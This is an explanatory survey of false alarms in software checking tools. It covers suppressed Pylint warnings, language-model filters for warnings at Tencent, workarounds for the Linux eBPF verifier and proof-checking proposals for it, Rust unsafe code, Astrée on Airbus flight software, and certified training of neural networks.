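Only 9 per cent of respondents said they had used an analyser and stopped. About a quarter of those stopped because their team no longer required it, and another 18 per cent because they had moved to a team or company that didn't use one. So team policy, rather than personal taste, explains part of the decision to stop. Another 30 per cent of respondents said they didn't use analysers at all, and their reasons may be different.

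False alarms are also the most common complaint in research on security tools. Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold (2024), in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, reviewed 89 papers and found that more than two-thirds mentioned false alarms as a problem for developers, nearly twice as many as mentioned poor output, the next most common complaint. But this only counts how often researchers mention a problem, and they may mention false alarms partly because the problem is already well known.

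### Suppressed warnings

Suppressions leave a record in the code, so researchers can count them without relying on what developers say. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, examined 46 popular open-source Python projects that use the analyser Pylint. They found 7,357 suppressions, or about one for every 900 lines of code. Fourteen projects had none, and one had 3,200. These figures understate how much developers suppress, because they leave out warnings that 26 of the projects also filtered out in a settings file.

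Most of these suppressions silenced minor warnings. More than a third concerned conventions such as naming, while about 10 per cent concerned bugs and run-time errors, and 0.5 per cent concerned security.

Hu and colleagues then studied ten of the projects in detail and found that 952 of the 1,873 suppressions (50.8 per cent) had no effect because there was no warning for them to hide. This can happen when a programmer fixes the underlying problem and forgets to remove the suppression. It also happened when Pylint's developers renamed a check, which left 99 suppressions using the old name.

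A leftover suppression does no harm until the code changes, but it then hides any new warning of the same kind in the part of the code it covers. Hu and colleagues found 59 cases in which an existing suppression, useless or not, later hid further warnings, at least 184 in total. In one case, a comment near the top of a file hid three warnings at first and later another 56, all about a different part of the program. In 36 of the 59 cases, the hidden warnings came from a change made by someone other than the person who added the suppression. The warnings did not necessarily point to serious bugs, but the person who made the change had never decided to ignore them.

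Why do developers suppress warnings in the first place? For the Python projects, Hu and colleagues looked for reasons in the code and its history, and asked the developers. They gathered explanations covering 206 suppressed warnings:

| Reason | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Developer accepted the warning but chose not to fix it | 100 |
| False alarm | 63 |
| Misleading message | 12 |
| Correct warning about somebody else's code | 9 |
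| Unknown | 22 |

False alarms account for 31 per cent of the warnings that developers left unfixed. Of the 100 warnings that developers accepted but did not fix, 73 conflicted with the project's coding style and 26 seemed not worth the effort to fix. Including warnings that students left unfixed in Java and JavaScript coursework raises the overall share of false alarms only to 34 per cent. In the JavaScript projects, 51 of the 53 false alarms came from one outdated component that couldn't parse two of the language's keywords, so fixing one bug would have removed nearly all of them.

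The sample of reasons comes from only 33 sets of changes to the Python projects. Still, many of these suppressions would probably remain even if the verifier raised no false alarms, because the developers disagreed with the rule or didn't think it mattered.

### Language models as filters

Since about 2023, researchers have tried to reduce triage work with large language models. The model reads a warning and the surrounding code and judges whether the warning is false. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 433 warnings about advertising software at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Reviewers had already found 328 of them to be false and 105 to be real bugs.

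Tencent's check is stricter than most advisory ones. The analyser scans every change, a developer must examine every warning, and a second person checks any warnings the developer calls false. Each round takes about ten minutes. The false alarm rate was 76 per cent in the data, and above 90 per cent counting the warnings Du and colleagues excluded, many because the surrounding code was missing. Microsoft's developers said they would not tolerate a rate close to that, but Tencent's developers review the warnings because their company requires it.

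The most accurate filter, LLM4PFA, combines a language model with ordinary program analysis. The analysis identifies the conditions required for the program to reach the suspected fault, and the model judges whether they can all be true at once. The numbers below are derived from the rates Du and colleagues report.

| Filter | False alarms removed (of 328) | Real bugs discarded (of 105) |
|---|---|---|
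| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | about 148 | about 36 |
| LLM4PFA with GPT-4o | about 321 | about 26 |
| LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 | about 308 | about 13 |
| LineVul, an older machine-learning tool | 328 | 105 |

LineVul classified every warning as false and was 76 per cent accurate, because 76 per cent of the warnings were false. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of performance when most warnings are false.

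With Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA would leave people with about 112 warnings to read instead of 433, and more than 80 per cent of those would be real. Each warning takes about 17 seconds and costs about 12 cents to process. At 10 to 20 minutes each, the 321 discarded warnings would have taken people between 54 and 107 hours to review. Since 13 real bugs were lost, that is roughly four to eight hours of work saved for each one. That may be worthwhile if the lost bug makes an advertisement load slowly, but not if it lets an intruder into a payment system.

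Du and colleagues therefore suggest that the filter should replace only one of Tencent's two rounds of human review. Keeping the discarded warnings at the bottom of the list would also help, because people could still check a sample of them. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models would probably discard fewer warnings about real bugs. But a filter that discards warnings on a model's judgement makes the whole check unsound, even if the analyser is sound. To keep the check sound, the filter would have to prove that each discarded warning is false.

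### Improving the check itself

Another way to reduce false alarms is to change the rules that produce them. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) did this for CodeQL, a security analyser whose rules users can read and rewrite. They reviewed 500 false alarms by hand. In 37 per cent, CodeQL had missed a safeguard in the code, such as a check on the input. In another 57 per cent, the suspicious pattern was there but the context made it harmless. For example, CodeQL warned that a user's request could influence which file a program copied, but only administrators could make that request.

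False alarms of that second kind come less from loose approximation than from a rule that ignores who uses the program and how. More computing power wouldn't remove them, because somebody has to specify whom the developers trust.

Sajadi and colleagues rewrote the rules to recognise the patterns they had found. The new rules removed 409 of the 500 false alarms they had studied, but only 15.8 per cent of the results in the full data, because many of the patterns were specific to one project. They also removed 7 of the 56 correct results. Unlike a language model's verdict on a single warning, a rewritten rule can be inspected and produces the same output every time.

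Sajadi and colleagues tried using two AI coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, to adapt the rules to individual projects. The agents succeeded in 56 and 62 per cent of tasks when given the rewritten rules as a starting point, but each succeeded in only 28 per cent without them. If agents get better at this, a complaint about a false alarm could lead to a better check for that project instead of another suppressed warning. Each change would still need testing against known bugs, because it is easy to remove false alarms by making the check miss real bugs.

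### Do false alarms cause neglect?

Developers in these studies say they ignore tools that are usually wrong, as one would expect. But nearly all the evidence is observational, and false alarms tend to come with other faults. An analyser that produces many of them may also have confusing messages, run slowly and report problems long after the programmer has moved on to other work. Google changed the timing, wording, suggested fixes and error rate of its tools' warnings together, so its success doesn't show how much each change mattered.

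Distrust may itself raise the recorded rate of false alarms, because in Coverity's experience people who distrusted the tool labelled more real bugs as false. A high rate of what Google calls effective false positives can't explain why nobody acted on the warnings, because Google defines an effective false positive as a warning that nobody acted on.

The most rigorous of these studies, *Which Alert Removals are Beneficial?* (Amit, 2026), instead tests whether fixing warnings does any good. Amit randomly divided files from Python projects into two groups and fixed 521 warnings by hand in one of them. Splitting up functions that Pylint had flagged as too complicated made them simpler. To look for an effect on bugs, Amit used the history of ordinary projects and compared the share of changes that were bug fixes before and after a warning disappeared. That share fell by about 4 percentage points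 on average when programmers had dealt with a function with too many branches by moving code into a new function. But of 328 cases in which a complexity warning disappeared, the share fell in only 41 per cent.

Amit also found that programmers rarely remove such warnings. Of about 110,000 warnings in files that people edited over six months, 95 per cent were still there at the end. The study excluded warnings that point directly to errors, so most of these warnings correctly identified untidy code. Programmers can therefore leave most warnings unfixed even when false alarms are not the main problem, and in many cases this may do them little harm.

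To separate these explanations, researchers could give randomly chosen teams the same analyser, with the same messages at the same point in their work, and vary only the number of false alarms. If the teams with fewer false alarms fixed more of the real faults, that would be good evidence that false alarms cause developers to neglect warnings. If they fixed about as many as the other teams, safety would probably improve more from better wording, better timing or a rule that developers agree with than from a more precise analyser.

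## Compulsory checks on code: the Linux kernel, Rust and flight software

A programmer can ignore most warnings from a static analyser. But the Linux kernel has a verifier for a class of small programs that run inside it, and loads them only after the verifier has proved them safe. If the verifier rejects a safe program, the developer has to rewrite it, get the verifier changed or do without the program.

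### What the kernel's verifier tracks

The verifier checks programs written for eBPF, which lets administrators add code to a running kernel. Companies use eBPF to direct network traffic, schedule work on processors and monitor other software. A fault in kernel code can crash the whole machine, so eBPF programs have to meet requirements that *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists. A program may use only memory that the kernel has made available to it, and must treat the data there as the right type. It must also release every lock it takes, stay within a small fixed amount of working memory, and finish running.

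The developer writes the program in C or Rust, and a compiler turns it into *bytecode*, a list of simple instructions. The verifier steps through the bytecode along every path the program might take. For each value, it records whether the value is a number or a *pointer*, the address of a place in memory. For a number, it also records the lowest and highest possible values and which binary digits are certain. For a pointer, it records what kind of memory the pointer leads to and how far into that memory it could reach. The verifier rejects the program if, according to these records, any read or write could fall outside the permitted memory.

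The verifier also stops after processing a million instructions, counting an instruction again each time it returns to it. Loops can reach this limit quickly because, according to LWN's *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution*, the verifier goes through a simple loop one iteration at a time. A loop of ten instructions that runs 200,000 times would take two million steps to check, so the verifier would reject it even if it were harmless.

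### How developers get safe programs accepted

Jia and colleagues searched the histories of popular eBPF projects, including the networking software Cilium, for changes that developers made because of the verifier. They found 72 and confirmed that the original program was safe in every case.

| What the developers did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Split a program into smaller ones, or simplified it | 27 |
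| Steered the compiler towards bytecode that the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Changed the code to help the verifier follow it | 15 |
| Worked around a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Rewrote a standard library function | 1 |

The rows add up to 74, apparently because Jia and colleagues also classified two cases from the research projects BMC and Electrode. They looked only for cases of trouble with the verifier, so the table shows how developers respond to false rejections but not how often false rejections occur.

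The 22 cases of steering the compiler come from a mismatch between the compiler and the verifier, which different people maintain. In one case, from Cilium, the kernel's interface declares a field as a 32-bit number, although it stands for the address where a packet's data begins. The compiler copied the field with a 32-bit instruction, so the verifier treated the copy as an ordinary number and rejected the program for using it to read the packet. Cilium's developers rewrote the copying step in assembly language, which the compiler leaves unchanged.

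Many eBPF programs pass the verifier only if the developer compiles them at one particular optimisation level. The choice of compiler also matters. Gupta (2026) notes in *BPF Kernel Verifier meets GCC* that the verifier evolved alongside the LLVM compiler and has difficulty with code compiled by GCC.

Upgrading the kernel can also break a program that used to pass verification, as Alden (2025) reports in *In search of a stable BPF verifier*. Keeping an old kernel can cause problems too. Cilium's developers once had to avoid a valid way of reading memory because of a verifier bug that the kernel's developers had fixed, but not in every version that Cilium's users were running.

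Redesigning a program to satisfy the verifier can make it much more complex, as happened with the cache program BMC. BMC speeds up Memcached, which keeps frequently requested data in memory, by answering many requests inside the kernel. Its logic needs only two programs, one for incoming packets and one for outgoing packets. Together they exceeded the verifier's limits, so the developers split them into seven. Each program passes control to the next through a one-way jump that can't easily carry data, so the developers had to store intermediate results in a shared table.

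Splitting the code wasn't enough. Part of BMC searches through a packet one byte at a time, and although this code correctly checked that it stayed inside the packet, it still had too many branches for the verifier. The developers got it accepted by capping the amount of data BMC could handle, which made an already safe program less useful without making it safer.

The kernel has since raised its limits, but Jia and colleagues also rewrote BMC for Rex, their own system, which doesn't use the verifier. The new version had 326 lines of Rust instead of 513 lines of C and was slightly faster, handling 1.98 million requests a second on eight processor cores, compared with 1.92 million. Rust's built-in features account for some of the reduction in code length, though the verifier would reject the same Rust code if it were compiled for eBPF.

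Workarounds take time, and according to *ePass* (Huang, 2025), they also make code more complicated and harder to read, and sometimes introduce new bugs.

### How many rejections are false?

Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) got a different result from a larger sample in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*. They collected 936 reports of rejected programs from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's own tests, rebuilt the programs they could, and found 235 that a recent kernel still rejected. Developers had fixed 191 of these by changing the program's source code. In the other 44 (19 per cent), the source code was correct, and the fix was to the compiler or its settings (18 cases), the environment (14) or the verifier (12).

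Zheng and colleagues treat the 191 as program bugs, and many clearly are, such as missing null-pointer checks. But they sorted the cases by where the fix was made, and most of the workarounds in the Rex study also changed program source code. Some of the 191 may therefore be safe programs that developers rewrote to satisfy the verifier. The sample also leaves out false rejections that newer kernels have fixed, but it includes kernel tests, some of which exist to confirm that the verifier rejects bad programs. The share of false rejections among everyday users could be higher or lower than 19 per cent.

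The study is more conclusive about error messages. Nearly half of the rejections returned only a general "invalid argument" code, and one common message had nine different causes. Zheng and colleagues built a tool that finds the point where the verifier lost the information it needed, and tested it by asking language models to repair 75 rejected programs. Given one attempt per program, Qwen3.6 27B repaired 22 using the verifier's own log and 38 using the tool's explanation. The clearer message made rejected programs easier to repair even though the verifier was no more precise.

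### The code that the verifier doesn't check

An eBPF program can do little by itself. To look up the current process, for example, it calls a *helper function*, a piece of ordinary kernel code. The verifier checks the values the program passes to the helper but not the helper's own code. Helpers therefore let eBPF programs do things that the verifier could not approve.

In *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) counted 249 helper functions in Linux 5.18 and found that about 50 more were added every two years. More than a third of these helpers could lead to calls to at least 500 other kernel functions. Of the 40 security-related bugs they found in two years of kernel fixes, 22 were in the verifier and 18 in helpers.

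The group also wrote programs that passed the verifier and then broke its guarantees. One crashed the kernel by passing a helper a structure that contained an invalid pointer, because the verifier didn't check the structure deeply enough to catch it. Another nested calls to a loop helper and ran for 800 seconds. The group calculated that with more nesting it could run for millions of years, although the verifier is supposed to ensure that every program finishes.

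According to this paper, the verifier's strictness is one reason there are so many helpers, because developers ask for a new helper when they can't get their own code verified. This explains only some of the helpers, since a program would need others to reach the kernel's data even if the verifier were perfect. Rex, which several of the same researchers built, keeps the helpers that interact with the kernel and drops those that exist only because of the verifier's limits, including the loop helper and one that compares pieces of text.

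One advantage of helpers as an escape hatch is that an eBPF programmer can't add one alone, because kernel developers write them. But nothing in an eBPF program marks which helper calls are dangerous.

### Finding a proof outside the kernel

A more precise verifier would reject fewer safe programs, but precise reasoning takes a lot of code, and a bug in that code could let an unsafe program into the kernel. The automatic *solvers* that engineers use for such reasoning have more than 500,000 lines of code.

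BCF, a system by Hao Sun and Zhendong Su, avoids this problem by using a solver outside the kernel to search for a proof. The kernel contains only a *proof checker*, a small program that confirms each step of the proof. In November 2025 Sun posted *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (2025) to the kernel developers' mailing list, with a short program as an example.

1. The program takes a random 32-bit number.
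2. It shifts the number 31 places to the right and fills the gap with copies of the sign bit, the digit that shows whether the number is negative. The result is either 0 or −1.
3. It combines the result with −134, keeping only the binary digits that are 1 in both. This leaves either 0 or −134.
4. If the value is greater than −1, the program jumps to the end. Otherwise the value must be −134.
5. If the value is anything other than −136, the program jumps to the end. It always does so here.
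6. It copies a value from a register (a storage slot in the processor) that it has never filled.

Step 6 would be an error, but the program can't reach it. The ordinary verifier can't prove this because, after step 3, it records the value's range and which digits are certain, but not that the uncertain digits all come from the same sign bit. Since −136 fits both the range and the certain digits, the verifier continues to step 6 and rejects the program.

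BCF takes over at that point. It goes back through the steps that led there and writes them as an exact formula, with s as the random number:

t = (s ≫ 31) & −134

To reach step 6, t would have to be at most −1 and also equal to −136. BCF sends these conditions to the solver, which finds that no value of s satisfies them and returns a proof of 715 steps. The kernel's checker goes through the proof once, confirming that each step follows one of about 50 fixed rules and that the proof ends with the statement BCF requires. The verifier then drops the impossible path and continues.

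The kernel doesn't have to trust the solver, because the checker rejects faulty proofs, whether they come from a bug in the solver or from an attacker who has replaced it. The kernel's developers would still have to make sure that the checker, which has about 5,000 lines, and the code that turns the program's steps into a formula are correct. The largest proof in Sun's tests was 8.4 megabytes, and the checker processed it in less than about three seconds.

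With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected, or 79 per cent. Sun explained that the 512 came from 1,588 compiled files, some of which were the same source code compiled with different settings, and that the count left out files that the verifier had processed in the same way. The 512 are therefore not all independent pieces of software. Separately, Huang (2026), in *Research Update*, found that BCF could resolve 19 of 23 safe programs that the verifier had rejected, a similar share. That sample is small, and Huang's team had collected it to test a competing system.

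### How the kernel's maintainers responded

Alexei Starovoitov (2025), one of the maintainers of eBPF, sent the first reply eight days later, noting that it was not yet a review. Starovoitov had looked at many of the failures and found that lots were alike. The paper on BCF gave three examples of patterns that cause the verifier to reject safe code, and Starovoitov asked what other gaps there were. The answer matters because, if a few patterns caused most false rejections, it might be simpler to extend the verifier to handle them than to add a proof checker.

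Sun replied with more cases. In one, a program copies a number and exits if the copy is greater than 499. It later limits the original number to at most 511 and uses it as a position in a table of 501 bytes. The access is safe because the original is also at most 499. But the verifier applies the limit of 499 only to the copy, so it rejects the program because it might reach position 511. Sun argued that small improvements to the verifier would not easily fix such cases, though many of the other failures did have similar causes.

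By late 2026 the maintainers had turned instead to improving error messages. In *Redesign Verification Errors*, part of the kernel's log for August 2026, Kumar Kartikeya Dwivedi introduced messages that give the broken rule, the relevant line of source code, the earlier steps that led to the failure and a suggested repair. Linus Torvalds merged this work for Linux 7.3, and the accompanying list of changes doesn't mention a proof checker.

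In *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, a proposal for a conference talk in October 2026, Fink (2026) describes the kernel as still both searching for a proof and checking it. Fink and colleagues want to go further than BCF by having a program outside the kernel supply the whole safety argument, including facts about loops that the verifier now has to work out itself. Their prototype handles only some eBPF programs. In *VEP*, Wu, Feng and colleagues also use a small proof checker, but they ask developers to annotate their source code to help with the proof.

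### Run-time checks and a trusted compiler

Rex removes the verifier. The programmer writes in a restricted form of Rust, and the Rust compiler enforces most of the safety rules. Rex makes other checks while the program runs. If a program tries to read past the end of an array or uses too much working memory, Rex stops it, releases its locks and removes it from the kernel. A timer stops programs that run too long. Rex therefore doesn't have to predict whether a loop will finish within a million steps, and it accepts every loop that finishes in time.

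The verifier aims to show in advance that a program will never go wrong, whereas Rex lets some faulty programs start and prevents them from crashing the kernel. That may be enough for a cache, because Memcached can still answer requests without it. It works less well for a program that filters out attacks, because the protection disappears when Rex removes the program.

The run-time checks added little overhead in the tests by Jia and colleagues. Taking and releasing a lock took about 183 nanoseconds instead of 130, and the rewritten BMC was no slower overall. The larger drawback is that the kernel's safety would depend on the Rust compiler, which is bigger than the eBPF verifier, and on about 360 lines of unchecked Rust that connect Rex programs to the kernel.

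The kernel's maintainers don't accept that trade. Alden (2026) reports in *BPF in the agentic era* that Starovoitov told a developers' meeting the verifier must stay in the kernel because the kernel can't trust anything outside it. Starovoitov also wanted eBPF to work well with Rust, so that the compiler catches ordinary mistakes first and almost everything it accepts then passes the verifier. Run-time checks would deal with what the verifier can't prove. Starovoitov promised that in a few months "there will be no fighting the verifier anymore" for people who write in Rust.

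Huang's system, ePass, already combines the two approaches. When the verifier rejects a program, ePass can add a run-time check, such as one that stops the program if a position lies outside a table, and resubmit the altered program. If ePass makes a mistake, the verifier should reject the result, so the kernel doesn't have to trust ePass. Huang reports that ePass resolved 21 of the 23 falsely rejected programs, two more than BCF. Unlike BCF, it can also repair problems that the compiler introduced.

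### Rust's marked exceptions

Rust is a compulsory check in its own right, because the compiler won't build a program that breaks its rules. Its *borrow checker* controls references, which let one part of a program use data that belongs to another. While one part can change a piece of data through a reference, no other part may use that data. This rule prevents many errors that are common in C and C++, such as using memory after the program has given it up, but it also excludes some safe programs:

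```rust
let mut a = [10, 20];
let x = &mut a[0];
let y = &mut a[1];
*x += 1;
*y += 1;
```

The second line creates a reference that can change the first number in a list, and the third line creates one that can change the second number. The numbers are separate, so the program is safe. But the borrow checker doesn't compare positions in a list, so it treats both references as pointing to the same data and rejects the third line.

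The programmer can call `split_at_mut`, a function in Rust's standard library that divides a list into two non-overlapping parts. Its developers faced the same problem, so they put the critical step in a block marked `unsafe`. There, the compiler allows a few operations it can't check, such as following a raw pointer, but still enforces its other rules. Whoever writes the block must make sure it is safe. Other programmers can call the function without writing any unsafe code, and reviewers can find the risky lines by searching for `unsafe`.

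In *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?*, Evans, Campbell and Soffa (2020) found the word `unsafe` in fewer than 30 per cent of Rust libraries, but more than half relied on unsafe code, often in another library that they called.

Most unsafe code doesn't seem to be a response to false rejections like the one above. *Understanding Memory and Thread Safety Practices and Issues in Real-World Rust Programs* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) examined 600 uses of unsafe code. Of these, 42 per cent were to reuse existing code, such as a C library, 22 per cent were to make the program faster, and 14 per cent were to share data between parts of the program that run at the same time. *How Do Programmers Use Unsafe Rust?* (Astrauskas, Matheja and colleagues, 2020) also found extensive use of unsafe features, especially for working with other languages, though most of the unsafe code was simple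 and well contained.

Google's experience with Android suggests that a compulsory check can work well despite these exceptions. In *Rust in Android* (2025), Jeff Vander Stoep reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's approximately 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. The historical rate in Android's C and C++ code was about 1,000 vulnerabilities per million lines.

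About 4 per cent of the Rust code, or some 200,000 lines, was in unsafe blocks. If those lines had been as faulty as the C and C++ code, they alone would have contained about 200 vulnerabilities. The comparison makes Rust look somewhat safer than it is, because much of the Rust code is newer and people have had less time to find its faults. But the code's age is unlikely to explain most of such a large difference.

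Rust also saved Google's developers work. They had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes, and Rust changes spent 25 per cent less time in code review. These figures don't come from an experiment, and the teams that chose Rust may differ from the others. But if the compiler does prevent later problems, developers have their own reason to accept its false rejections.

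### Astrée and the Airbus flight controls

Airbus made its check tolerable in a different way, by using an analyser that researchers had built for its kind of program. Astrée, developed at the École normale supérieure in Paris, looks for run-time errors in C programs, such as division by zero, access outside an array and numbers too large to store. It is sound for these errors, so if it raises no alarms, the program has none of them.

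Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, began with a general-purpose analyser that raised 1,200 false alarms on a flight-control program, too many for it to be of much use. They traced alarms to their causes, then adjusted the analyser's settings or gave it a new way of describing values. This reduced the number of false alarms to 11.

Digital filters, which smooth the readings from an aircraft's sensors, needed one of these new descriptions. Suppose a filter calculates each output from its two previous outputs and a new reading r, which is always between −1 and 1:

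xₙ₊₁ = 1.5xₙ − 0.7xₙ₋₁ + r

If the filter starts at zero, its output always stays between −10 and 10, because the two earlier outputs partly cancel each other. An analyser that keeps only a range for each output can't account for this, so it has to assume that one earlier output was at its highest and the other at its lowest. After ten steps its range is about −508 to 508, and it keeps growing, so the analyser eventually warns that the output might become too large to store.

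Astrée's developers added a way to describe a filter's successive outputs in pairs. Astrée treats each pair as a point on a plane and can show that every new step keeps the points inside a certain ellipse, which gives the output a fixed limit. This description is of little use for most software, but it removes many false alarms in programs with many filters.

By November 2003 Astrée could analyse the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, a program of 132,000 lines, with no false alarms. The analysis took an hour and 20 minutes on an ordinary computer, according to *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* by Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2005). The team then adapted Astrée to the software of the A380.

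The program's style made this possible. Engineers generated most of the code automatically from diagrams, so the same patterns recurred and one improvement could remove many alarms. The code also avoided features that are hard to analyse, such as requesting new memory while running. Zero alarms meant only that the program was free of the run-time errors Astrée looks for, so the software could still have given the pilot the wrong response.

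### Why developers accept Rust and Astrée

Rust and Astrée let developers deal with a false alarm without giving up the rest of the check. A Rust programmer can mark a few lines as unsafe, and Airbus engineers could change Astrée's settings or ask its makers to improve it. An eBPF programmer can't exempt a line, and improvements to the verifier arrive only with a newer kernel.

The kernel could not simply copy Rust's solution. A mistake in an unsafe block usually endangers only the program that contains it, whereas a mistake in an exempt part of an eBPF program could crash the whole machine. Reviewers would have to approve every exemption, as kernel developers now approve helpers. Tuning the verifier as Astrée's makers did would also be harder, because eBPF programs come from many companies and do very different things.

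It also matters when an error is reported and whether the message refers to code the programmer wrote. A Rust programmer learns about a broken rule while writing the code, and the message refers to that code. The eBPF verifier runs after compilation, and until recently its messages mostly described bytecode that the programmer had never seen. Dwivedi's new messages and Starovoitov's plans for Rust are both meant to give eBPF programmers feedback more like Rust's, and neither requires a verifier that can prove more.

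People who use Rust have mostly chosen it, and Airbus chose Astrée, so developers who have a check forced on them may not be as satisfied. eBPF programmers also have some choice, since they could write a kernel module instead, which doesn't have to pass the verifier. Yet many write for eBPF and rearrange safe code until it passes, presumably because customers are more willing to install a program if the kernel has checked that it won't crash their machines.

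## Training neural networks to satisfy a verifier

When a verifier rejects a safe eBPF program, the programmer can rearrange the code by hand, but the developers of a neural network have to change how they train it. Verifiers can prove far more about a network trained this way, but it gives more wrong answers than one trained normally.

### The smallest margin

An image classifier is *locally robust* at an image if the correct label keeps the highest score under every allowed change. The *margin* of the correct label over another label is the difference between their scores. A verifier checks local robustness by looking for the smallest margin any allowed change can produce, and approves if that margin is above zero.

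Researchers usually let every pixel value change independently by up to a fixed amount. A limit of 8/255 means a change of up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale computers use for brightness, a difference people can barely see.

Take a tiny network with one input, x, which can be anything from −1 to 1, and suppose the margin is

1.5 − relu(x) − relu(−x)

Here relu(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. At least one of the two relu terms is always zero, and the other is at most 1, so the margin never falls below 0.5 and the network is safe.

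*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) applies the interval arithmetic from the division example to a network, layer by layer. It bounds each relu term between 0 and 1, but ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same x, so it allows for both being 1 at once. Its lower bound for the margin is therefore 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and it rejects the network.

A better verifier can fix this with *branch and bound*, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. If x is at least 0, relu(−x) is 0 and the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5. The same bound holds when x is at most 0, so the verifier approves. Checking two cases is fast, but a real network may have thousands of ReLUs to split on.

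The developer can also keep the verifier and change the network. If the developer multiplies both relu terms by 0.7, IBP's bound becomes 1.5 − 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.1 and the network passes. The original network already met the specification, so the change only removes a false rejection. It also makes the scores respond less to the input. That does no harm in this example, but a real network has to respond strongly to some differences between images to tell them apart.

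Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how easy they are to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Relusplitter that rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing its outputs. Competition organisers use it to make difficult test cases.

### Putting the verifier into the training

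Training adjusts a network's numbers to reduce a *loss*, which measures how badly the network is doing. With two labels and a margin m, the usual loss is

log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The training loss is close to zero when the margin is large and grows as the margin shrinks. Ordinary training uses the margin for the unaltered image. To make a network robust, developers would like to use the margin under the worst allowed change to the image, but computing that margin is as hard as exact verification.

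They can approximate it from either side. In *adversarial training*, an attack program searches for a harmful change, and the network trains on the altered image. The attack may miss the worst change, so this loss can be too low. *Certified training* aims to produce a network that a verifier can prove robust. Its simplest form puts IBP's lower bound for the margin into the formula, which gives a loss that can be too high. For the tiny network, the losses are:

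| Margin used | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered input (x = 0) | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Worst input (x = 1 or −1) | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| IBP's lower bound | −0.5 | 0.97 |

Multiplying the ReLU terms by 0.7 reduces the IBP loss from 0.97 to 0.64. Minimising this loss will therefore push the network towards smaller weights, even though it was already safe.

Pure IBP training restricts networks so much that newer methods mix it with attacks. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares several of these methods, including SABR and MTL-IBP. SABR first runs an attack, then applies IBP only to a small region around the harmful input the attack found. In the example, the attack might find x = 1. For the region from 0.8 to 1, IBP gives a lower bound of 0.5 on the margin, which is the true minimum, so the loss is 0.47.

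MTL-IBP takes a weighted average:

loss = α × (IBP loss) + (1 − α) × (attack loss)

Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training and setting it to 1 gives pure IBP training. With α at 0.5, the loss in the example is about 0.72.

Neither SABR's loss nor MTL-IBP's is a sound bound, so a low loss proves nothing about the network. This is acceptable because a sound verifier with branch and bound later checks the trained network on each test image. During training, the IBP part only has to make the network easy enough for that verifier to handle.

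Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, add an adversarially trained network as a teacher. Their method, AD-CERT, trains a new network to give attacked images the same probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered ones, while also reducing the IBP loss.

Developers who train this way also need to know which verifier their network will face. Maleki and Adibi warn that a network trained with one bounding method can get a lower certified accuracy from a verifier that uses another. The network itself is no less robust. A regulator who required a particular verifier would therefore favour developers who had trained for it.

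### Why looser bounds train better

A less precise verifier is usually a better guide for training than a more precise one. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small network to recognise handwritten digits with five bounding methods, and certified each result with the method used to train it. IBP, the loosest method, certified 86.8 per cent of test images, while CROWN, the tightest, certified 70.2 per cent. IBP also came first in most of their other tests, though another method beat it by less than a percentage point with one network trained on pictures of clothing.

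Jovanović and colleagues proved that if training always found the best possible network, a strictly tighter method could never do worse. When a tighter method does do worse, the cause must therefore be the way training searches for a network. Training takes small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss, which works badly if a small change to the network can make the loss jump.

They give a small example in which a network computes relu(x + w) + 1, where x is between −1 and 1 and training can adjust w. The lowest possible output is 1 whenever w is between −1 and 1, and IBP gives a lower bound of 1 for all those values. CROWN switches between two ways of bounding a ReLU, so its lower bound is 1 when w is at or just below zero but drops to almost 0 when w is just above zero. The slope on one side of the jump can't be used to predict it. Other tight methods have no jumps, but their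 loss is so uneven that training gets stuck.

To test the effect of jumps, the researchers made loosened versions of IBP with different numbers of jumps. At a moderate degree of loosening, the version with the fewest jumps certified about 82 per cent of images and the version with the most certified 57 per cent. With almost no loosening, the number of jumps made no difference. Jumps can therefore greatly reduce the share of images certified, but the experiment doesn't show how much of CROWN's shortfall they account for.

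*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) explains what IBP training does to the network, mostly by analysing simplified networks without ReLUs. IBP loses precision where contributions to a result cancel. Suppose one layer computes 3x and 2x, and the next subtracts them to get x. If x can vary by 1 in either direction, so can the result, but IBP adds the variations of 3 and 2 and allows for 5 in either direction. If the second layer adds instead, the result is 5x and IBP's bound is exact.

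Mao and colleagues define *tightness* as the true range divided by IBP's range. It is 0.2 for the subtracting network and 1 for the adding one. They found that IBP training raises tightness, so it tends to produce networks with fewer such cancellations.

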